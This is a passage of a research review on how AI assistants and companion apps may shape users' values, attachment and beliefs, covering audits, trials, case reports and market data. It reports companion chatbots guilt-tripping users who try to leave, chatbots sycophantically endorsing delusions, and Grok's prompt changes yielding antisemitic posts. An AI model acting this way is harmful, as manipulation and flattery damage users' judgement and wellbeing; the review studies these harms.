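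Ratings were lower where there were signs that users had already acted against their values, as expected, since regret was one of the signs. Ratings stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company monitoring its ratings would therefore get some warning about the messages users regretted but none about the false beliefs. The theory of induced preference change predicts that ratings would not reveal these beliefs, but users who were drawn to a conspiracy theory from the start would also have liked hearing that they were right.

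The rise in potential for distortion was sharpest from about June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users click thumbs-down over broken code, and personal conversations make up more of the rated ones. The fall in software's share of rated conversations and the rise in positive ratings both fit this explanation. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

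The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to distort the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from varying numbers of candidates. Selecting from more candidates optimises harder for the model's score. The share of selected replies that supported a distortion barely changed as the number of candidates grew. The preference model did not amplify the problem, as raw ratings might have, but it did not reliably penalise such replies either.

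One of their examples shows how hard it is to say which reply a good preference model should favor. A user with a report due, a pile of laundry and no lunch asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, rest briefly and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the commanding reply 0.838 and the other −0.139. Under the logistic formula given earlier, that gap implies that people would prefer the commanding reply about 73% of the time. Sharma and colleagues classify the commanding reply as disempowering, though the user might reasonably disagree. They also admit that their automatic grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

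### Following the same people

All the studies of Claude treat each conversation separately, which limits what they can find out about values. Mitchell and colleagues point out that ten mentions of low mood in one evening may be idle curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks could be a warning sign. Likewise, someone who asks once whether a partner is selfish may just be venting, but someone who asks every Sunday for a year may be gradually changing their view of what they owe other people, and no single conversation would show that change.

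Outside researchers can follow people over time if users share their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their data under European privacy law and donate it. The donated data included 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average participant was active for nearly two years. Most participants had presumably written their messages without expecting a researcher to see them.

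Over that time, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation next rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. Users also discussed a wider range of subjects, talked more about health and mental health, and disclosed more about themselves.

That is a large change in who steers the conversation, but most of the steering is probably trivial, such as when a user accepts an offer to turn some notes into a table. ChatGPT made a suggestion in about 43% of exchanges, and users accepted a little under half of those suggestions. The rise may also be due more to ChatGPT making more suggestions than to users becoming more compliant. The suggestions that matter for values are those that change the question, as when a person asks about salaries and ChatGPT offers to help them think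 about whether their relationship is holding them back.

The participants were also heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, and 300 of them can't represent hundreds of millions of users. Other donated collections are even smaller and more selective. *Who's in Charge?* covers an enormous random sample, but Anthropic holds the data, and two of the four researchers worked there. They published results that don't flatter the company and released their rating instructions so that other providers could repeat the analysis. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations, and a provider with worse figures wouldn't have to publish them.

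Neither kind of record measures what users valued before or after they began using an assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, while Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to combine conversation records with established questionnaires, including Schwartz's. If Karnam's 300 participants had completed Schwartz's questionnaire twice, a year apart, researchers could have checked whether those who asked ChatGPT about their relationships changed differently from those who asked about spreadsheets. That comparison still couldn't isolate the assistant's effect without random assignment, because people whose priorities are already shifting are more likely to start asking an assistant about them.

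## Trials, surveys and case reports on companion apps and attachment

The Claude transcripts in which the user seemed emotionally attached to the assistant tended to have more potential for distortion. Developers of companion apps try to create this kind of attachment, so these apps are a good place to look for its effects. Researchers have also randomly assigned people to different chatbots in month-long trials, which isn't possible with records of ordinary use.

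### What a companion app sells

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi give the user a character to return to, whereas a general assistant such as ChatGPT usually has one default manner and responds when given a task. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) lists the usual features of companion apps as a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and long-term memory. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) sees attachment as the clearest difference between the two kinds of product, because companion developers aim for it as well as for engagement.

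Companion apps sell subscriptions and extras, and some carry advertisements, so their income depends on people coming back. General assistants sell subscriptions too, but a user can get what they paid for by having a spreadsheet fixed and leaving. A legal article, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), objects to advertising inside companion apps in particular, because users come to these conversations expecting intimacy and trust.

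De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how AI companions reply when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it chatted for four exchanges, said goodbye and recorded the reply. The researchers then looked for replies aimed at keeping the user in the conversation, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the companion grabbing their arm in role-play.

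Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The researchers' headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31%.

The contrast with Flourish suggests that the business model matters, but Flourish is only one app, and Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it carries advertisements. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters. Users create many of these, so some may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be and other users liked it.

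In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those told that Jessie had one more thing to say and 42 to 63 seconds for those who got the other tactics. Curiosity explained the extra time when Jessie had one more thing to say, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

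Politeness may explain part of this effect, since the manipulative farewells left users something to answer, while the standard farewell closed the conversation. A harmless question about the user's evening might have held people nearly as long, but the experiment didn't include one. Still, the audit shows that companion apps pushed against a wish to leave that the user had stated one line earlier, even if this extended the chat by only a minute or so.

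### How many people use AI for company

Survey estimates of how common AI companions are vary widely, mainly because the surveys define companions differently. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* cites a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. A third of those users had discussed something important or serious with one instead of with a person. Autonomy found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had tried a companion and that two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Only a quarter said they trusted companions "completely" or "quite a bit".

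The British communications regulator, Ofcom, published a discussion paper called *Artificial Intimacy* on 24 November 2026, along with narrower surveys. Ofcom's summary of the survey results, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, reports that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, but only 9% of those users had turned to one for company or someone to talk to. Role-play was more common, at 35% of users aged 13 to 17.

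Ofcom surveyed 2,081 adults, 64% of whom used chatbots. Among those users, 12% had asked for relationship or other personal advice, and 12% had interacted with an AI character. Half of the people who had interacted with a character felt emotionally connected to it, and 14% sometimes forgot that it wasn't a real person. These last two figures come from only about 160 people, so their margin of error is up to 8 percentage points. If the figures are accurate, about 4% of British adults feel emotionally connected to an AI character.

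Much of people's attachment to AI probably forms outside companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of that third, 68% used general assistants and 5% used a product designed for companionship.

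None of these surveys can show how chatbots affect people. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 12% of British children who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to. If lonely children seek out chatbots, a survey will find that chatbot users are lonelier than other children, even if the chatbots have no effect or help a little.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal one or whatever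 the person liked).

The differences between the groups were small. After adjustment for time spent chatting, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely than the people who typed, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The expressive voice was associated with 0.11 less dependence than text on a five-point scale. People who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

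That adjustment for time makes the results harder to interpret. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. The adjustment compares people who chatted for equal times, so it removes any effect a voice had by keeping its users talking longer. Longer use is one of the main ways an appealing companion could do harm.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised slightly less with other people. But every participant had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the time of year could have produced both changes.

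In the trial's best-known finding, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even allowing for how they had started. But participants chose their own daily time, which ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The trial can't distinguish this from an effect of the chatting, but a future one could by capping daily time for a randomly chosen group.

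### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, changed a chatbot's personality with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers prepared five versions of the model along this range.

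Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half discussed British policy. The researchers also randomised whether the model could use earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference for warm models |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
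| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Relying on the AI between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not statistically significant |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. People became more attached to a warm model, but using it for a month did not measurably improve their health. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

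People randomly assigned to the warm model ended the month wanting more AI companionship, which is a real but narrow case of induced preference change. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

Approval of the warm models fell over time, although the theory of training on approval would also lead one to expect it to rise. In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more so. A company would see its advantage shrink if it tracked satisfaction, but might see nothing wrong if it tracked how many users came back.

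About 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. Some of the measured attachment may have been a simpler reaction to the study ending, since sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the final week, when people knew the study was about to finish.

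The change in beliefs about AI consciousness is the result most relevant to this report. Nobody told the model to argue that AI is conscious, yet people who used a warm version moved about five points towards believing that AI in general is. Attachment may explain the shift, but so may the model's repeated mentions of its feelings and experiences, which users could take as evidence. Testing a warm model that never claimed an inner life would help separate these explanations.

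Neither month-long trial gave people a values questionnaire, so a shift in what participants cared about could have gone unnoticed.

### Delusions during intensive use

Some people have developed fixed false beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews what researchers know about these cases. An earlier paper gathered 20 cases from media reports of people who came to believe that they were undergoing a spiritual awakening, that the AI was sentient or that it loved them. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who led that work, told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that these people had clear delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thought that doctors would expect in schizophrenia.

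The chatbot's part in some of these exchanges is hard to dismiss. One man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis and reportedly said it contained references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Another man, aged 47 and with no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

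The largest study of delusional conversations with chatbots covers 19 users and 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and users tended to continue the conversation after a message that expressed romantic interest or endorsed a delusion. The study shows in detail how a delusion grows in conversation, but because it covers only affected users, it can't explain why many other people get sycophantic replies without becoming deluded.

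Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, warn clinicians against calling every such case "AI psychosis". They suggest the chatbot usually triggers, prolongs or shapes a change in belief, without being its only cause. Early cases included people who took dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease, took prescribed amphetamines or misused other drugs. Many had been sleeping badly. Heavy use may itself be an early symptom, because people whose world has started to feel strange may go to a chatbot for reassurance. Some patients became less convinced after a break from the chatbot, while others stayed deluded.

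The first published clinical case shows how hard it is to separate these causes. A patient with no earlier psychosis became psychotic while using a chatbot, recovered, and relapsed after returning to it. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication before the relapse. Otherwise, this pattern would be fairly strong evidence that the chatbot contributed.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 560,000 people if 800 million use ChatGPT each week. But some of them would have been ill anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many. The research is also very new. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

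### Deaths, lawsuits and limits on minors

The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) recounts the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company in 2024. Other families have since sued OpenAI over the deaths of relatives who used ChatGPT.

Lawsuits can reveal chat logs that researchers would never otherwise see. These logs can show what a chatbot wrote to somebody in distress, but not what that person would have done without the chatbot. Families also sue only when something terrible has happened, so court records don't cover people whom a companion comforted or even kept alive.

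The cases have nonetheless changed what companies and governments do. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. That month, US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions. The British government plans to keep under-18s away from sexualised chatbots and to make children take breaks.

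Attachment also makes adult users vulnerable to a company's decision to change or withdraw their companion. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika's users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play, and some ChatGPT users protested at losing GPT-4o.

### Does attachment make people easier to influence?

Morrin and colleagues offer the most explicit account of why it might. They treat what a chatbot writes as testimony, like a remark from an acquaintance. How far it moves someone depends on how reliable they take it to be (its precision, $\pi_{AI}$) compared with how sure they already are ($\pi_{self}$). In the standard formula for combining two estimates,

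$$\text{new view} = \text{old view} + \frac{\pi_{AI}}{\pi_{AI} + \pi_{self}}\,(\text{AI's view} - \text{old view})$$

Suppose the job-seeker from the earlier example rates their partner's selfishness at 3 out of 10 with a precision of 4, and a chatbot's replies imply a 7. If they give the chatbot a precision of 1, their rating rises to 3.8. If months of friendly conversation have raised that precision to 4, the same replies raise the rating to 5.

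Morrin and colleagues describe the features that could raise this precision as adjustable. Memory lets a chatbot return to earlier themes, so that a story builds up across conversations. Warmth makes the chatbot feel dependable. Training that rewards agreement leads it to repeat the user's own ideas with apparent support. A developer could also adjust each feature to lower the precision, for instance by having the model voice more doubt. The paper presents all these effects as hypotheses.

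If the chatbot agrees with the job-seeker's rating of 3, the formula leaves the rating unchanged but doubles its precision from 4 to 8. A friend who later argues for a 7, with a precision of 4, then moves the job-seeker to 4.3 instead of 5. The mistake is to count the chatbot's answer as independent evidence when it only repeated the job-seeker's view.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Lucy Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that a false belief can arise from the exchange between a user and a chatbot, rather than from either alone. The user may supply the original error, which the chatbot then accepts and elaborates. In Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis*, Osler gives the mundane example of a chatbot that misremembers which Tate gallery somebody visited. The same process could affect someone's account of why a relationship failed, where there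 is no record like a ticket to check it against.

Dohnány and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which the shared belief and the user's sense of a relationship with the AI strengthen each other while the user sees less of other people. They showed in a simulation that this loop can arise, but not how often it does.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain. Kirk and colleagues' trial is good evidence that a warmer manner causes attachment, and some evidence that it makes people rely on the AI a little more. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on attachment. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious. The trial lasted a month, which may be too short for a shared history to have much effect.

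Warmth can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer, and their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. A warm companion could therefore mislead people more often even if they trusted it no more than a cold one.

There is much less evidence for the crucial step, that attachment leads to greater influence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warm wording didn't change people's judgements of a quarrel, and in Rahman and colleagues' study, people's opinion of the assistant didn't explain how far their value priorities moved. Morrin and colleagues themselves cite research in which people took more advice from a model they thought intelligent than from one they thought conscious. These findings suggest that competence persuades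 people more than friendship does. But Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues used short conversations with an unfamiliar assistant, so participants had no time to become attached.

A direct test would give people a warm or a cold model for a month, then have both groups discuss the same new subject with a model that used the same arguments. If an ordinary persuasive conversation moves opinions by about 9 points, attachment adds a fifth to that, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the groups would differ by about 0.07 SD. Detecting that difference would take roughly 3,000 people in each group.

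Even then, the participants would differ from the people in the case reports. Kirk and colleagues' volunteers spent at most three and a half hours with their model over the month, while researchers watched for signs of harm. The 47-year-old man in the media report spent more than 80 times as long with his.

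## Evidence on many people relying on a few providers

The case reports of delusions describe a few people whose beliefs changed a great deal. Assistants could also matter by slightly changing a very large number of people. The total effect would depend on how many people use the same assistant and whether different assistants push people in the same direction.

### Users and market shares

By early November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), citing Adam Fry, the head of the consumer product. 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. A monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once during the month, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

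The table combines three measures. The first column uses data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. The second uses Similarweb's web traffic data, reported by 林. The third uses survey data from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

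| Assistant | Share of monthly users worldwide, May 2026 | Share of website traffic, October 2026 | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 55.7% | 44% |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 24.2% | 24% |
| Claude | 10.3% | 11.5% | 6% |
| Grok | 3.3% | – | 8% |
| Meta AI | 2.5% | – | 14% |
| Copilot | 1.6% | – | 17% |

Three companies have 84% of the market on the first measure, but none of the columns measures reliance precisely. The first counts people twice if they use two assistants, and the second leaves out phone apps. Gemini's figures also exclude Google Search, whose separate AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users. Copilot does far better in the American survey than in the worldwide count, which shows how much the results depend on the method.

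There is less information about how much time people spend with assistants. Financial Express' *Beyond the Chatbot* says ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day with it in late 2025 and Gemini users spent 11, but doesn't give a source. People seem to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

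### Advice, personal matters and politics

Most of this use has little to do with values. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. David Deming, one of the researchers, reports in the newsletter Forklightning that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. He also reports that 260 million messages a day, or 10.2% of the total, were about learning, so 1.9% would be roughly 48 million messages a day.

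That share probably leaves out many conversations that involve values. The researchers gave each message only one of 24 topics, and a question about whether to take a job in another city could count as practical guidance. That category was still the largest in September 2026, with 28.1% of messages, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. But it also includes tutoring and how-to advice, so most of it isn't about life decisions. The 6% of Claude conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives is a closer measure, though Claude's users may not be typical. Anthropic reports that users mentioned having sought support elsewhere in 22% of those conversations. The rest may have done so without mentioning it, but some users told Claude they were using it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

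Politics is rarer, making up about 0.5% of American Claude conversations in April and May 2026, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*. Home furnishing had roughly the same share. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, or about one in 6,700 of all American Claude conversations. Primary elections raised the political share by around 20%.

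Other collections give higher figures. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations as political, and the share ranged from 3.3% to 18.7% across three datasets. In about nine out of ten political messages, users wanted something practical, such as information or help with a document, rather than to argue for a view. Definitions of "political" differ, and so do the users, since some of these datasets come from free research sites.

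Political content can matter even when it is a small share of what people see. Free Systems points out that Facebook's executives used to defend the company by saying politics was only about 6% of users' feeds, which didn't settle the argument about Facebook's influence. Still, Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025) found that 53% of American adults never used a chatbot to learn about politics.

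### Why a common direction matters

Suppose assistants move each user's support for some policy by 1 point on a 100-point scale. Eight weeks of covert argument had close to that effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment, if opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points.

If each person's push goes in a random direction, the pushes nearly cancel out, and the average opinion among 10,000 people would typically move by only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ points. If all the pushes go the same way, the average moves by the full point. In a population that starts out evenly split, with the same standard deviation of 25, that shifts the split to about 51.6–48.4, enough to decide a close referendum. People would be unlikely to notice in either case, because each has moved by only one point.

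Tomašev and colleagues refer to a general version of this, the diversity prediction theorem:

$$(\text{error of the average})^2 = \text{average of } (\text{individual error})^2 - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the variance of people's estimates. If the push is the only error, each person's squared error is 1 whether the pushes are split evenly between the two directions or all go the same way. An even split gives a diversity of 1 and a group error of zero, while a common push gives a diversity of zero and a group error of 1.

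Real users fall somewhere between these extremes, since people who share an assistant may get the same push. If provider $i$ has a share $s_i$ of users, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the directions in which any two providers push, the average opinion typically moves by

$$\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i s_i^2}$$

points. With the market shares of May 2026 and providers that lean independently ($\rho = 0$), this comes to about 0.55 points. A hundred equal providers would bring it down to 0.1. But if any two providers push the same way nine times out of ten ($\rho = 0.8$), the figure is 0.93 with today's shares and still 0.90 with a hundred equal providers. Competition protects public opinion only to the extent that competitors have different slants.

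Cancelling out across users also helps only with collective outcomes such as elections. If a single assistant has tilted the job-seeker's decision, an opposite tilt in a stranger's decision doesn't correct it. To benefit, the job-seeker would have to consult several advisers whose errors differ.

### Do assistants lean the same way?

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a research review by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), suggests that many people rely on a few providers to a considerable degree. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared four models' answers with World Values Survey responses from Egypt and the United States. The models leaned towards Western and especially American values, even when the researchers wrote to them in Arabic. When asked to answer as a particular kind of person, the models were worst at imitating people who were poorer, less educated, female or young.

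Training on human preferences may narrow the range further. Ghosh and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers had about 50% less entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, after this training. Halving entropy is equivalent to going from four equally likely answers to two.

The review links this to the raters. Among those who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 89% had been to university and nearly half were aged 25 to 34. That fits the educated slant, but 53% of them were Southeast Asian, so the raters' own culture can't fully explain the Western slant. The mostly English and Western text used in pre-training is a more likely source.

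The evidence for one shared slant is mixed. Most larger models lean slightly left on average, but the same model can be more right-wing on immigration and more left-wing on reproductive rights. Buyl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models and found that they reflected their makers' ideologies, so the slants of a Chinese model and an American one may partly cancel out. That helps less when most people in a country use assistants from the same few American companies.

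Assistants also make what people produce more alike. In a study by Anderson and colleagues (2024), people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas more similar to one another's than people who used a different creativity tool did. Each person's own list was just as varied, so users couldn't have spotted the similarity from their own work. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that essays written with an assistant were more uniform, and that this continued after the writers stopped using one.

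Similar essays don't show that the writers have come to value the same things. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people towards personal values, but those people's values did not detectably converge. Small groups and a single ten-minute conversation may not be enough to reveal convergence, so the experiment provides little evidence about what years of use would do.

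### How xAI changed Grok

A slant can also be a company's choice. The clearest example is Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic.

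In July xAI itself instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and apologised, though it blamed a wider set of instructions for the posts.

Grok's politics also seem to have changed in less dramatic ways. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes that place people on a partisan scale, and found that only Grok had noticeably shifted in response to the changed politics in Washington.

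These episodes show that a few lines of text can change an assistant's political answers for all its users at once, much as the GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT's manner. They don't show that Grok's users changed their opinions. People found out quickly because Grok's replies on X are public and the results were grotesque. If a company introduced a mild slant into private conversations, outsiders could detect it only by asking the assistant the same questions repeatedly over months.

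Grok's small share of users also limited its reach. If Grok shifted all its users by 1 point and other assistants had no effect, the average among users of all assistants would move by about 0.03 points. The same shift among ChatGPT's users could move the average by 0.46 points. But the Grok figure leaves out people who read its replies on X without opening the assistant.

### Models that learn from people who have learned from models

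A slant could also grow without anyone choosing it. Providers train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer, and older models may already have influenced both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lock a whole population into a confident but false belief.

As with a chatbot that repeats one user's own view, the problem is that users count the same evidence twice. Suppose many users lean slightly towards the view that young people should put career first. The next model learns this view from them and repeats it in a neutral tone. Each user becomes more certain of it, and the model after that learns from these more certain users.

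Qiu and colleagues model one assistant and $N-1$ users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Users also gather evidence of their own, but never talk to each other. The assistant gives each user's stated belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the assistant's a weight $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. They prove that the users never settle on the truth if

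$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group locks into an error. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and everyone eventually gets the right answer.

With a billion users, the condition seems almost certain to be met, but the weights would probably change as the number of users grew. The researchers note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If training gives the assistant the average of its users' confidence instead of the sum, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the assistant more than they trusted themselves. Some do, but this is a much stronger requirement than the one in the original formula.

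In a simulation, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 100 people with different opinions on a controversial question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then revised theirs. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the question of how history should remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two groups, and after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9.

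It is hard to know how much of this would happen with real people. The same model played every simulated person and the authority, so some of the agreement may come from that model's tendencies. The researchers also instructed the simulated people to consult the authority in each round, told them how far to trust it, and gave them no new facts that could have corrected them.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They analysed 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

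Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change wasn't just due to new users. All six measures pointed to a fall, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't ($p = 0.07$).

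The drops in diversity are only weak evidence of a feedback loop. People may bring a narrower set of questions to a new version because of what it is good at. The measure also reflects the subjects people type about rather than the opinions they hold, so a thousand users asking about abortion would lower measured diversity even if they disagreed completely. Nobody traced whether the new versions had learned from people whom the older ones had influenced. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies, which have longer records and can assign users at random, could test the loop properly.

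### What could keep assistants different

Competition has increased, with ChatGPT's share of users falling from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, according to Business Standard. If the slants are independent, the formula above gives a typical shift in average opinion of just under 0.7 points for the earlier date and 0.55 for the later one. However, 林 reports that ChatGPT's share of web traffic has recovered slightly since April, and that Google has an advantage not reflected in the figures because people come across Gemini in Search, Android and Chrome without choosing it.

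New providers can introduce assistants with different political slants. Brookings describes chatbots that have appeared on conservative social media sites, though their performance is uneven. If people pick the assistant that already agrees with them, the assistants' effects on users' views may cancel out in the national average while the two political sides move further apart.

Users can also ask for a different perspective, but this only partly works. The Western slant in AlKhamissi and colleagues' audit persisted despite prompts meant to remove it, and Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that models drift out of an assigned persona within about eight exchanges. Deeper personalisation creates other problems. Qiu and colleagues argue that it replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, it can tie people to their past values. When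 circumstances changed suddenly, simulated users with a strongly influential assistant kept values that no longer fit, while those with a weakly influential one soon recovered. Assistants that updated their picture of the user faster did less harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give groups more control. A church or a newspaper could retrain one to reflect its own outlook, and the original developer couldn't alter that copy overnight the way xAI altered Grok. But many products built on the same model may still share any slant it had.

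Other researchers want to build variety into the assistant itself. Ghosh and colleagues describe three versions proposed by Sorensen and colleagues. An assistant could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular set of values on request, or give each answer about as often as people in the population hold it. In a system called modular pluralism, a main model draws on several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community.

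Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several characters side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. The job-seeker would see the case for the move next to the partner's side, and would have to weigh the two. This addresses the problem of a single confident answer, but the characters would usually run on the same model. If that model gives too little weight to family ties, the sceptic and the optimist may both do the same, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

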